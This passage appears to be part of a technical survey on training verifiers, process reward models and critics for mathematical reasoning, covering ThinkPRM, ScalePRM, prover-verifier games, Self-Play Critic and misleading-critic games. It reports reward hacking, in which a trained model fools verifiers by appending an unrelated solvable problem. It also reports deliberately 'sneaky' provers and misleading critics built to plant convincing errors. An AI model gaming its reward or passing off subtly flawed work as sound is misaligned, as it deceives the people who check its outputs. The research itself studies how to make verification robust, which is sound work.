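In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using step labels from people. They started with reasoning models, which already write at length before answering but were erratic verifiers without further training. Some got stuck in loops or solved the problem afresh instead of checking the solution. One raised doubts about several steps of a faulty geometry solution but still concluded, "I'll say yes, but with some reservations."

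The team sampled written checks from one such model and kept 1,000 in which every step verdict matched the human label, about half of them for correct solutions. Training on these checks produced ThinkPRM. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 87.3 on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench and 85.7 on Omni-MATH, up from 72.8 and 67.8 before training.

Part of this gain came from the model giving a usable verdict more often. Before training, 13% to 19% of its checks lacked one, compared with 2.3% afterwards. Prompting the untrained model to look for the first wrong step before giving its verdict achieved about a third of the gain on OlympiadBench, with a score of 77.7, and half of it on Omni-MATH, with 76.6. These scores seem to be for yes-or-no verdicts on whole solutions, since the team estimates that random guessing would score 39.1 and 32.7, far more than it could by naming the right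 step among eight or nine. ThinkPRM's scores are therefore not comparable with those of verifiers that have to locate the error.

ThinkPRM was trained only on mathematics but also worked in other subjects. It beat a classifier trained on about 90 times as many step labels by 8% at choosing answers to physics questions and by 4.5% at choosing programs. The physics test had only 86 questions, so its lead there was about seven questions.

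*ScalePRM* used no human labels or answer keys. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model checked each training solution 16 times, and a majority vote of those checks decided whether each step was correct. The researchers then used one check that agreed with the majority on every step as a training example. They trained one verifier to give only a verdict on each step and another to write a reason before each verdict. The table gives both verifiers' ProcessBench scores, this time for locating the first error.

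| Source of the training checks | Verdicts only | Reasons and verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| A single check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| A check written with the correct answer in view | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Majority of 16 checks | 67.5 | 65.7 |

GPT-4o scored 61.9 on the same test. Voting worked better than giving the checker the correct answer, apparently because a checker that knows the answer relies on it too much. It passes flawed steps when the solution's final answer is right and faults sound steps when that answer is wrong. The researchers labelled 788 steps themselves and agreed with the majority vote on 89% of them, compared with 76% for a single check.

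The verifier that wrote reasons was worse at finding errors in every row, but it worked better as a reward. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on its verdicts averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 44.1% when trained with the verifier without reasons and 43.9% with an answer key. *ScalePRM* attributes the gain to the richer feedback in the written reasons, but in this comparison the reward used only the final verdict, so the model in training never received the reasons. A more likely explanation is that ProcessBench grades whether a verifier locates the error, while the reward depends on whether its overall verdict is right. Two of the six tests have only 30 problems each, so the averages are noisy.

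The verifiers were easy to fool at first. The model being trained learned to follow a failed solution with an unrelated problem that it could solve. The verifiers gave these responses full marks while real accuracy fell to nearly zero. The researchers stopped this without improving the verifiers, by adding a formatting rule that allowed one answer and nothing after it.

### Reading confidence directly

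In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) returned to scoring answers without a written check. Their judge, built on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, reads a question with a list of options and outputs a probability for each one. Since judges tend to favour certain positions, they ask every question with the options in both orders and average the results. They then use 1,024 labelled answers to *calibrate* the probabilities, so that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 should be correct.

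The judge evaluated 4,451 answers that a small model had written to problems it mostly failed. For each answer, the judge had to choose the first wrong step or "no step contains an error". Its confidence in the second option separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.698 for a judge on the same base model that only read off the probability of each option's letter. The new judge declared 9.6% of the failed solutions free of errors, while the other judge declared 14.4% free of errors.

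On those hard problems, however, the judge's scores were a weaker reward than the answer key. The small model's accuracy on a test of 500 competition problems rose from 72.2% to 74.1% after training on the judge's scores, and to 75.3% after training on the answer key. With only one run for each reward, that gap is within the noise, but accuracy on the training problems was also higher with the answer key. The two rewards had done about equally well with a broader mix of problems, at 76.8% and 76.9%.

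Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the shortfall to overconfidence. On hard problems, the judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. Correct answers earned an average reward of 0.73. Wrong ones still earned 0.41, partly because the reward gave credit for the steps before the first error. The training method compares each answer's reward with the average for eight answers to the same problem. If only one of the eight is correct, its reward is 0.88 above the average when the answer key sets the rewards, but only 0.28 above with these rewards. AUROC does not measure this weakness because, like best-of-N accuracy, it depends only on the order of the scores.

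On ProcessBench the judge scored 77.2 without writing any text, about ten points above *ScalePRM*'s best verifier, so a verifier can evidently locate many errors without explaining them. This doesn't show that written checks are useless, because the judge's base model is newer and nearly twice as large. Agnihotri and Kapoor also did not train a model with a judge that writes checks.

### Looking for errors or writing like a checker

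Training by imitation teaches a model to predict every word of a check. ThinkPRM's training checks averaged about 1,000 tokens, and the verdicts were only a small part of them, so a model can predict the text well by learning its layout and phrasing. GenRM clearly picked up some of both. Its checks use the heading "Expected Answer", which comes from the prompt that gave Gemini a correct solution, even though GenRM is not given one.

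The heading is useful because GenRM usually works out its own version of the step under it and compares that with the original, which is how it caught the mistake about Tim's bundle. This may be why training on solving problems improved the verifier. It also means that the verifier will struggle to check solutions to problems it can't solve.

Comparing answers doesn't always reveal where a solution went wrong. In one problem, the task is to find Jim's age today, given that John is 28 and was twice Jim's age 20 years ago. The solution calls their ages then 2x and x, but mistakenly subtracts 20 years from each. GenRM marked this step and the next three as correct. It rejected only the last line, because it had calculated Jim's age as 24 and the solution gave 44. In another check, it marked a correct total of 7.5 hours as wrong, then offered 7.5 hours as the correction. Both solutions were wrong,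 so both checks reached the right verdict and would have passed the filter on GenRM's training data.

The best evidence that the content of the checks matters comes from Khalifa and colleagues, who trained one verifier on 65,000 checks in which every step verdict matched the human labels, and another on 128,000 checks in which only the overall verdict had to be right. The second verifier was substantially worse at guiding a search for solutions. If the models had learned only the style of a check, the larger set should have worked at least as well.

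Imitation therefore seems to teach verifiers some real checking, which they do mostly by solving the problem again. But even the stricter filter compares only the verdicts on each step, so a check with a bad reason for a correct verdict can still pass. DeepSeekMath-V2 later addressed this by rewarding a verifier according to whether the flaws it reports exist.

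## Prover-verifier games, which train on deliberately wrong solutions

GenRM and ThinkPRM learned from errors that generators made when attempting correct solutions. A verifier trained this way still gives high scores to some wrong solutions, and a generator trained on those scores tends to learn to produce them, as when *ScalePRM*'s verifiers gave full marks to answers about unrelated problems. A prover-verifier game searches for such solutions during training. A large model, the prover, writes solutions that are deliberately wrong and as convincing as possible, and a small verifier learns to reject them.

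Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) ran the main experiment with language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school word problems. They mainly wanted to make the prover's solutions more legible, meaning easier to check, but the game also produces a verifier that is harder to fool. In each round, a model produces new errors that the current verifier tends to miss, whereas CriticGPT's contractors had to think of each bug themselves.

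### Why the verifier commits first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea, adapting it from interactive proofs in complexity theory, where a weak but trustworthy verifier exchanges messages with a powerful prover that may lie. In the paper's game, the verifier earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers "yes", even when the correct answer is "no".

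One toy task was to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. If the image had no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it. Verifiers trained with a fully cooperative prover were easy to deceive.

Anil and colleagues proved that the order of play matters. If the prover commits to a strategy first, the verifier can exploit any pattern in its messages, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information about the answer. If the verifier commits first, before it sees the problem, the prover can only respond to a fixed rule, so the verifier does best by choosing a rule that only true evidence can satisfy. Game theorists call the stable outcome of such a game a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the player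 that commits first has chosen the best strategy given that the other will respond as well as possible.

### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to judging written solutions. Let x be a problem, h(x) the solution from a prover told to be helpful, and s(x) the solution from a prover told to be "sneaky". Let correct(x, z) be 1 if solution z has the right final answer and 0 if not, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. A perfectly checkable system has two properties:

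- **Completeness:** the helpful prover solves every problem and the verifier accepts every solution. For all x, correct(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** no prover from the same model family can get a wrong solution accepted. For all such s and all x, if correct(x, s(x)) = 0, then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

The verifier violates soundness when it misses a flaw. Completeness requires the helpful prover to write a correct solution and the verifier to accept it, so it fails if the verifier rejects a correct solution or if the helpful prover makes a mistake, even one the verifier catches.

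The paper's Theorem 1 assumes that a prover can be any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions. Under that assumption, a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they belong to a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader. To see why equilibrium requires soundness, suppose the verifier gives some wrong solution a score above zero. A sneaky prover that can write anything would earn more by submitting that solution, and the verifier would then be making an error that a perfect verifier avoids. At least one player would gain by changing strategy, so the game was not in equilibrium.

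Real models don't meet the assumption. A language model writes different solutions on different runs and can express only some of the possible rules, and Kirchner and colleagues point out that training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The proof also requires a sneaky prover that finds every wrong solution the verifier would accept. A real prover finds only some of them, so at best the verifier becomes sound against the tricks that provers have tried. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) showed that, even in theory, the guarantee for the original 2021 game fails when the restrictions on the players' strategies are loosened.

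### A round of training

The team added 100,000 ChatGPT-generated problems to GSM8K and split all the problems evenly between the prover and the verifier. In each round, the verifier first learned to judge solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each. The prover then trained against that verifier with PPO, and its prompt randomly assigned it one of the two roles. In the sneaky role, it was told that it was in a "dishonest mode" and should include a subtle flaw that would change the answer.

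Both models restarted from their initial weights each round, so only the verifier's training data changed between rounds. Some of that data always came from the original prover, whose errors were natural.

The verifier learned from pairs of solutions to the same problem. In training, its score V could be any number, and the loss for a correct solution z₊ and a wrong one z₋ was

−log σ(V(x, z₊) − V(x, z₋)) + λ·V²

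where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the small second term, applied to each solution's score, keeps scores near zero. If the correct solution scores 3 points higher, the first term is about 0.05. If the wrong one scores 3 points higher, it is about 3.05.

Raising or lowering both scores together leaves the first term unchanged, so a verifier can't improve that term by approving or rejecting everything. However, a score has no natural cut-off between "correct" and "wrong", so the paper reports how well the verifier ranks solutions and how hard it is to fool, but not its flaw recall or false alarm rate.

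Each solution is scored on how convincing it is, and its score is compared with the average for all the solutions that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. If the score is at or below the average, the prover's reward is −1. If the score is above the average, the reward is the difference between the two when the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky), and minus that difference when it doesn't. The table applies this rule to four solutions with invented scores that average 0.5.

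| Solution | Verifier's score | Margin over average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2.0 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Correct | 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1 | −1 |
| Correct | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the convincing wrong solution in the first row gets the lowest reward. A correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing gets no more than an unconvincing wrong one, which pushes the helpful prover to make its correct solutions convincing to the verifier.

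This reward breaks one of the theorem's conditions, that a solution that suits the role must always earn more than one that doesn't. In the sneaky column, the correct solution in the second row earns more than the wrong one in the third. The team also tried a reward that meets the condition, in which every solution that doesn't suit the role earns a fixed penalty and every other solution earns its score. It worked worse, because the sneaky prover did not take steadily longer to fool the verifier from one round to the next.

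Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles had drifted into different writing styles. Because nearly all helpful solutions are correct and nearly all sneaky ones are wrong, a verifier can do well by recognising the style without checking any mathematics. To test this, they trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. With the reward in the table, it separated the roles almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did no better than chance in the last. With the stricter reward, the roles stayed easy to tell apart throughout. Any critic that learns from planted errors could use the same shortcut if planting leaves recognisable signs in the text.

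### One problem, two wrong answers

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) follows one problem through the training. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so Shawna is 9 and her father is 45.

In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly works out that Shawna is 9, then writes that 5 times 9 is 36. This false multiplication is the only flaw, and a verifier can catch it without rereading the problem. Solutions like this one then went into the verifier's training data with the label "wrong". OpenAI explains that once a trick is in the data, it no longer convinces the next verifier, so the prover has to find another.

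By round 3, the sneaky prover calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both products are correct, but the first uses 5, which relates Shawna's age to her father's, instead of Aliya's age. To reject this solution, a verifier must compare the step with the problem, much as GenRM did when it detected that Tim's two streaming services cost $10 *each*.

The progression was less tidy across other problems. Early in round 1, one high-scoring answer about lemonade sales contained hardly any arithmetic and speculated that the seller's relatives had pressured him. A high-scoring solution from late in round 3 divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it had two people buy four gallons of paint when they needed only three. Another from the same stage treated November as having 11 days. In GPT-4's ratings of short portions of the sneaky solutions, the worst portion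 of each solution stayed very poor while the average portion improved, which suggests that later solutions generally contained a real flaw with sounder work around it.

### Attacking the verifiers

During training, the sneaky prover needed more and more steps to fool each new verifier. That alone is weak evidence that the verifiers had improved, because the helpful and sneaky provers were a single model with two prompts, and learning one role may have interfered with the other. The team therefore trained new provers that had only the sneaky role and shared no weights with the helpful one. They used three rewards:

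- the reward from the table
- the stricter reward, which pays the verifier's score for wrong solutions and a fixed penalty for correct ones
- the verifier's score alone, whether the solution was right or wrong

The first two attacks succeeded if 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third succeeded if the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, which would mean it had learned to get high scores from the verifier without solving problems.

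Later verifiers generally took longer to break, and larger ones were harder to break. When the verifier had about 1/100 of the prover's pre-training compute, no attack succeeded after round 0 within 8,000 training steps. With 1/1,000 of the compute, the first and third attacks kept finding exploits until round 4. These results don't rule out remaining exploits, since a longer attack might succeed, and Kirchner and colleagues did not try common methods such as searching for strings of text that trigger a high score.

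Another test is more relevant to natural errors. For each problem, the team took equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from the current *helpful* prover and checked whether the solution the verifier scored highest was correct. The top-scored solution was correct more often in later rounds. The wrong solutions were failed attempts at a right answer, so practice on deliberate errors may have helped the verifier with accidental ones. However, the prover's solutions were also becoming easier to check, and each round's verifier scored solutions from that round's prover, so the test doesn't separate the two effects.

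### How much smaller the verifier should be

Training went similarly for verifiers with between 1/1,000 and about 1/60 of the prover's compute, but it failed for those with the least and the most compute. When the verifier had 1/10,000 of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers. In response to the problem about Shawna's father, one of them repeatedly wrote that it would "define some useful concepts" and concluded that he paid 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier this limited may be unable to check the work at all.

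When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust from round to round, and the prover solved problems well but wrote hard-to-follow solutions. The suggested reason is that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it, so it keeps finding new exploits. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found a similar weakness in verifiers that resemble the solver.

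The researchers could not rule out that poor hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) caused both failures. That is plausible because they had tuned the mixture of old and new solutions only for the 1/1,000 verifier and reused it for the other sizes. So it is unclear whether the game would work between two equally strong models, as when a developer uses its best model as both generator and critic.

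### Forty-five seconds per solution

The team also tested whether solutions that are easier for a small model to check are also easier for people to check. They asked 75 contractors to judge solutions as correct or wrong, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They collected nearly 16,000 judgements. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions and did not see the verifier's scores.

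For comparison, the team also trained a prover only to reach correct answers. It began solving each problem in several ways within one response, and its writing later became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, contractors made nearly twice as many errors when judging its solutions as when judging those of the model before training. When the team trained provers with the game, contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round, and by the end they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original model's.

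Kirchner and colleagues also report that people found the sneaky prover's solutions harder to judge as training went on. The evidence is much weaker here, because it comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors and a one-minute limit. The contractors worked through the rounds in order over about a month, and the researchers warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue alone could have lowered accuracy in later rounds, while practice should have raised it and hidden part of the decline. The human evidence that provers wrote poorly when paired with an equally large verifier comes from the same pilot.

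### The cost in accuracy

The helpful prover solved more problems than the original model but fewer than the one trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60% and the other trained model's at about 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". They caution that they may have overestimated it, because their prover had to work out the answer and present it clearly in the same text. They propose letting one model solve the problem freely and a second rewrite the solution for the reader.

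Kim and Lee built such a system with small open models. A solver, trained only for correct answers, writes a solution. A faithful translator then rewrites it and is rewarded for keeping the solver's answer and convincing the verifier. A sneaky translator writes convincing solutions with wrong answers. On school mathematics, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the faithful translator 56.9%. Their own version of the original game reached only 22.3%, perhaps partly because its prover could not reason before writing its solution.

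Keeping the accuracy was the easier half of the task, because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and tells it to end with that answer. It is less clear whether the rewritten solutions are easier to check. Kim and Lee did not test this with people, and one of their examples is discouraging. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total, which is 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculates 42 and 126, then states the answer 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator gives the same two steps and the answer 126. The faithful version is shorter than it was before training, as Kim and Lee note, but it no longer shows the one step that would distinguish it from the sneaky version.

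### Harder tasks and missing labels

All of these results come from school math problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues describe the problems as relatively easy, with fairly standard solutions, and they did not test the verifiers on other subjects. Without an answer key, there is no way to determine which of the prover's solutions to reward in either role.

Hammond and Adam-Day moved to a harder task, checking whether Python programs meet a written specification. For each programming problem, GPT-4o mini inserted a subtle bug into one of two human-written solutions, typically by changing about seven characters, and tests confirmed that the altered program failed. GPT-4o then acted as the prover and a second copy of GPT-4o mini as the verifier. The prover did not write the programs, so the bugs stayed the same from round to round, and the game trained the verifier to withstand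 misleading arguments about code.

Hammond and Adam-Day compared several versions of the game with a verifier that trained alone. All of them improved accuracy modestly. The best two, which let the verifier question one or two provers over several turns, improved it by about 11%. But part of that lead probably came from the lone verifier being a weak baseline. The researchers trained the models only on their own past attempts in which the verifier had judged correctly. If a verifier with no skill accepts 20% of programs, and half the programs are correct, 80% of its correct verdicts will be rejections, so it will learn mostly from rejections. The lone verifier started out accepting too few programs, and training made this worse. When the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with the true labels, its accuracy rose sharply.

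*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) applies a similar loop to reward models for human preferences, where no answer key exists. An attacking model searches for responses that are unlike anything in the reward model's training data but still score above a good ordinary response. The researchers add about 1,000 of these pairs to the data, marking the ordinary response as better, and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. The labels are less reliable than in mathematics, because the method infers that a response is bad from its being unusual. If an unusual response were in fact excellent, the method would still mark it as worse and train the reward model to penalize a good response.

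None of these verifiers has to locate errors. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover could supply flawed solutions for training critics that write out their objections. An answer key would show that such a solution is wrong but not which step is faulty, so someone would still have to judge whether the critic had found the real flaw or invented one. In Self-Play Critic, the opponent plants its error in a single step, so the location is known from the start.

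## Self-Play Critic, whose opponent plants wrong steps

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the prover-verifier game to single steps instead of whole solutions. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the opponent, rewrites a correct step so that it is wrong. A second copy, the critic, reads the problem, the solution so far and the latest step, then writes a short critique and labels the step correct or incorrect. If the critic catches the error, it gets +1 and the opponent gets −1. If it approves the step, it gets −1 and the opponent gets +1.

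Both players first learn by imitating examples built from PRM800K, a set of 800,000 solution steps that OpenAI had people label. GPT-4 wrote out how to turn correct steps into wrong ones, each time using one of five kinds of error: a logical error, a miscalculation, a misread condition, a misused rule or a wrong approach. The opponent trained on 13,000 of these rewrites. For the critic, a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote long critiques, GPT-4o shortened them, and the team kept 21,800 whose verdicts matched the human labels. The paper says its method removes the need for people to label steps, but that is true only of the self-play, because this initial training relies on PRM800K's human labels.

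### Deciding that a step is wrong

In the paper's example, the problem is to convert the binary number 1011001 to base 4. Each base-4 digit stands for two binary digits, so the solution splits the number into pairs from the right (1, 01, 10, 01), converts them to 1, 1, 2 and 1, and writes 1121. The opponent chooses "calculation error" and writes 11121 instead. The critic wins by objecting that the digits combine to 1121.

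A model asked to plant an error may produce a harmless rewording, so Chen and colleagues use the solver, the model that wrote the original solution, to check that the altered step is wrong. The solver continues several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The pair enters the game only if at least 75% of the continuations from the original step reach the right answer and none from the altered step do. For example, suppose the solver makes eight attempts from each version. If seven of the attempts from 1121 finish correctly, and all eight from 11121 repeat the extra digit and reach a wrong answer, the success rates are 88% and 0%, and the altered step counts as wrong.

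Most rewrites fail this test. Against a 7-billion-parameter solver, 21.5% of the opponent's rewrites passed at the start and 33.6% passed after two rounds of training. Training penalizes the opponent for failed rewrites, which raises its pass rate. After one round, 25.4% of its rewrites passed when the team included failed rewrites in the opponent's training data, compared with only 12.1% when the team left them out.

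The test misses any false step from which the solver recovers. Suppose the opponent had altered an earlier step so that it grouped the binary digits from the left. A solver might notice the leftover digit at the end, start again from the right and reach 1121. A single recovery lifts the success rate above zero, which excludes the pair. The critic therefore gets no practice on errors that a capable solver tends to repair, even though a reader would want to know about them.

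Discarding such steps is at least safer than calling them correct, as a common rule that takes less compute does. That rule counts a step as correct if any continuation from it succeeds. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) found that steps with only a few successful continuations affect training like wrong steps labeled correct, because the successes often come from later self-correction. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared the rule's labels with human ones on PRM800K and found only 61% to 67% agreement, depending on the solver. Ignoring continuations that explicitly corrected the step raised agreement to between 67% and 71%. SPC's labels are probably better because its rule is much stricter, but they were not checked against human labels.

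SPC's rule can still label a correct step as wrong. A true but unhelpful step may cause the solver to fail every time. The solver may also fail repeatedly by chance. If it would succeed from the altered step 25% of the time, eight attempts would all fail about one time in ten. Conversely, a false step can be labeled correct, because those labels come from solutions with the right final answer. If the solver made a false step and later corrected it without saying so, the label can teach the critic to approve that step.

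Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, built a similar game that doesn't depend on the solver. A program compares the wording, numbers and order of operations in the altered step with those in a reference solution. It can label a step as wrong even if the error leaves the final answer intact, but it may also mark a correct step as wrong if the step takes an unusual route. The verifier may have made a similar mistake in the example the team highlights. It flagged a step in which the solver cancelled a factor that equals zero at x = 1, although the final answer was right. If the problem asked for a limit, the cancellation was legitimate.

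The verifier in that study accepted one solution that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms do not alternate, and another that used Jensen's inequality where the function was not concave. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their opponent struggled to plant errors about a theorem's preconditions. A critic trained this way learns mainly from the errors that its opponent can produce, and SPC's opponent has five types to choose from.

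### Guards against objecting to everything

If the critic saw only planted errors, it could win every game by objecting. The team therefore mixes in correct steps, and the critic gets −1 for objecting to one of them.

The training data also contains equal numbers of rewarded and penalised critiques, which is different from having equal numbers of correct and wrong steps. If a critic wins 80% of its games, 80% of its critiques receive +1, and training on all its critiques would mostly reinforce what it already does. Taking half from each group gives more weight to its mistakes. This balance alone would not stop a critic from objecting to everything, because when the step is a planted error, rewarding objections and penalising approvals both push the critic towards objecting. Training on correct steps has to provide the opposite push.

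Where possible, the team paired two critiques of the same step, one with the right verdict and one with the wrong one. The two therefore differ in the critique rather than in the difficulty of the step. After one round, the critic scored 76.8% on ProcessBench with these pairs and 75.0% without them.

Neither guard checks the critic's reasons. A critic that rejected 11121 because "the pairs should start from the left" would earn the same +1 as one that spotted the extra digit.

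### The need for an even match

Chen and colleagues had the critic judge one ProcessBench step at a time, although the benchmark was designed for finding the first error in a whole solution. Their test set had 1,700 wrong steps and 1,700 correct ones, so guessing would score 50%. The untrained model scored 62.8%. Imitation training raised this to 70.8%, the first round of self-play to 76.8% and the second to 77.7%. After either round, the critic scored higher than the distilled reasoning model that had drafted its training critiques, which scored 75.2%. The second round's 0.9-point gain is small enough to be noise, and on Omni-MATH, the hardest part of the test, the score fell from 70.3% to 69.2%.

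In the second round, the team first set the once-trained opponent against the once-trained critic, and the opponent won only 13.2% of the games. Training on the results cut the critic's score from 76.8% to 72.0%. The team then set the same opponent against the *original* critic, and the opponent won 32.5% of the games. Retraining the original critic on these games and the first round's data produced the score of 77.7%.

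One likely reason is that a lopsided game yields few usable pairs. The critic writes four critiques of each planted step, and a pair needs one right verdict and one wrong one. If every step were equally hard, the four critiques would include both about 43% of the time when the opponent wins 13.2% of games, and about 78% of the time when it wins 32.5%. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning methods that compare several attempts at a task get no training signal when all the attempts pass or all fail, and that designers of self-play often reward tasks of medium difficulty for this reason.

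The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the odds, though. In the successful run, the original critic wrote all the critiques it trained on, whereas two different critics wrote the data for the failed run. Chen and colleagues also mention overfitting as a possible cause. A second lopsided run, without paired critiques, fell from 75.0% to 71.6%, so the decline was probably not a fluke.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Hallucination Self-Play*. They trained a detector to find claims that a source document does not support. An opponent writes such claims, and the detector judges each one ten times. The opponent's reward is the share of attempts in which the detector misses the claim, so a claim caught once in ten attempts earns 0.9, but a claim that is never caught earns zero. To separate the effect of a changing opponent from that of extra training, the team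 also ran two rounds with an opponent that never learned. The detector's average score on 11 tests rose from 82.5 to 83.3 and then dropped to 73.6. With a learning opponent and the same amount of training, it rose to 83.8 and then 84.4.

That study also tested a 7-billion-parameter detector on RAGTruth, a benchmark with human labels. Before self-play, the detector had already trained on human labels. It caught 63.1% of the errors (recall), and 79.6% of its complaints were correct (precision). Over three rounds of self-play, recall rose to 69.9%, then 70.8%, then 72.4%, while precision had fallen to 77.2% by the end.

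The opponent in this game also needed checks, because it could win by writing a *faithful* answer, which the detector would rightly approve and the game would score as a missed error. The researchers therefore rewarded it only if its response left out the known correct answer or named something found in neither the question nor the document. Without these checks, none of the ten responses they read contained a real error, whereas nine in ten did once the checks were added. The sample is tiny, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance. SPC uses its solver test for the same purpose in mathematics.

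### Fewer errors caught on long reasoning

The ProcessBench scores average the critic's results on correct and wrong steps, so they can't show whether it caught more errors or raised fewer false alarms. Chen and colleagues report the two results separately on PRM800K and DeltaBench, which both contain equal numbers of correct and wrong steps. In DeltaBench, people marked the errors in long reasoning by models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, whereas SPC had trained only on short solutions.

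| Critic | PRM800K: wrong steps caught | PRM800K: correct steps approved | PRM800K: average | DeltaBench: wrong steps caught | DeltaBench: correct steps approved | DeltaBench: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 74.2% | 67.8% | 71.0% | 64.0% | 45.9% | 54.9% |
| After round 1 | 86.1% | 59.4% | 72.8% | 49.3% | 68.4% | 58.8% |
| After round 2 | 76.9% | 74.8% | 75.8% | 52.8% | 68.2% | 60.5% |

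On PRM800K, recall on both correct and wrong steps rose between the first row and the last. The gain on wrong steps was only 2.7 points, which could be chance, and the critic caught many more wrong steps after round 1 than it did at the end. Still, it raised fewer false alarms at the end than at the start, without missing more errors.

On DeltaBench, the average rose from 54.9% to 60.5% after the game, and the paper cites this as evidence that the critic generalises to long reasoning. But the whole gain came from the correct steps. On the test's 771 correct and 771 incorrect steps, the critic raised about 172 fewer false alarms but missed about 86 more errors. It approved 58% of all steps, up from 41% before the game.

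The critic did become better at telling correct steps from wrong ones. After self-play, it caught 52.8% of the errors and approved 68.2% of the correct steps. If it had reached that error rate just by turning objections into approvals at random, it would have approved only about 55% of the correct steps. But it also became more inclined to approve steps in general, which outweighed the gain in skill. The critic from before self-play would therefore miss fewer errors in long reasoning, though it would object to more than half of the correct steps.

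Neither version of the critic would be much use for pointing out rare errors. If 50 of 1,000 steps were wrong, the critic from before the game would catch 32 of them and raise 514 false alarms, and the final critic would catch 26 and raise 302. Even with the final critic, only about 8% of the steps it flagged would be wrong.

The average also hides larger differences between other verifiers. Math-Shepherd, an older process reward model, caught 98.8% of the wrong steps on DeltaBench but approved only 7.7% of the correct ones, for an average of 53.3%. A Qwen process reward model caught only 26.8% of the wrong steps but approved 90.1% of the correct ones, for an average of 58.5%. A critic's lean can also vary by benchmark. After round 1, SPC leaned towards objecting on PRM800K and towards approving on DeltaBench.

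The solver test may have contributed to the lost recall. Reasoning models often make a false start and correct it later, and SPC's rule excludes errors from which the solver recovers. If many of DeltaBench's errors are like this, the critic had little training in flagging them. The team did not test this explanation, and the unfamiliar style of long reasoning alone could explain the drop.

False alarms do less harm when the critic guides a solver. In another experiment, the solver wrote one step at a time and tried again, up to five times, whenever the critic objected, so a false alarm usually only added some computing. On MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen solver rose from 78.0% to 83.0%. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, which reasons at length, rose from 87.7% to 92.3%, but fell from 53.8% to 52.6% on the 30 problems of a harder contest,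 AIME 2024. The critic can be useful on long reasoning even though it missed nearly half of the errors in DeltaBench.

### Critics that may mislead

SPC penalizes its critic for false objections. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead trained some critics to make them, so that the model receiving the criticism would learn which criticism to accept. In their Critic-Discernment Game, a solver first answers a mathematics problem. If the answer is wrong, a helpful critic points out the mistake without giving the correction. If the answer is right, a misleading critic invents a mistake. The solver doesn't know which critic it faces, and both critics receive the same instructions so that the solver can't tell them apart by style.

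The solver earns 1 if it ends with the right answer, plus a bonus if it was right from the start. The helpful critic earns 1 when a wrong answer becomes right, and the misleading critic earns 1 when a right answer becomes wrong. In one game, the solver claimed that the word THAT has no repeated letters and counted 24 ways to arrange them. The critic pointed to the two Ts, and the solver corrected its answer to 12. In another, the solver correctly calculated the mean of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5 as 31/90. A misleading critic objected that this was "the reciprocal of the sum", and after a muddled revision the solver changed its answer to 31/30.

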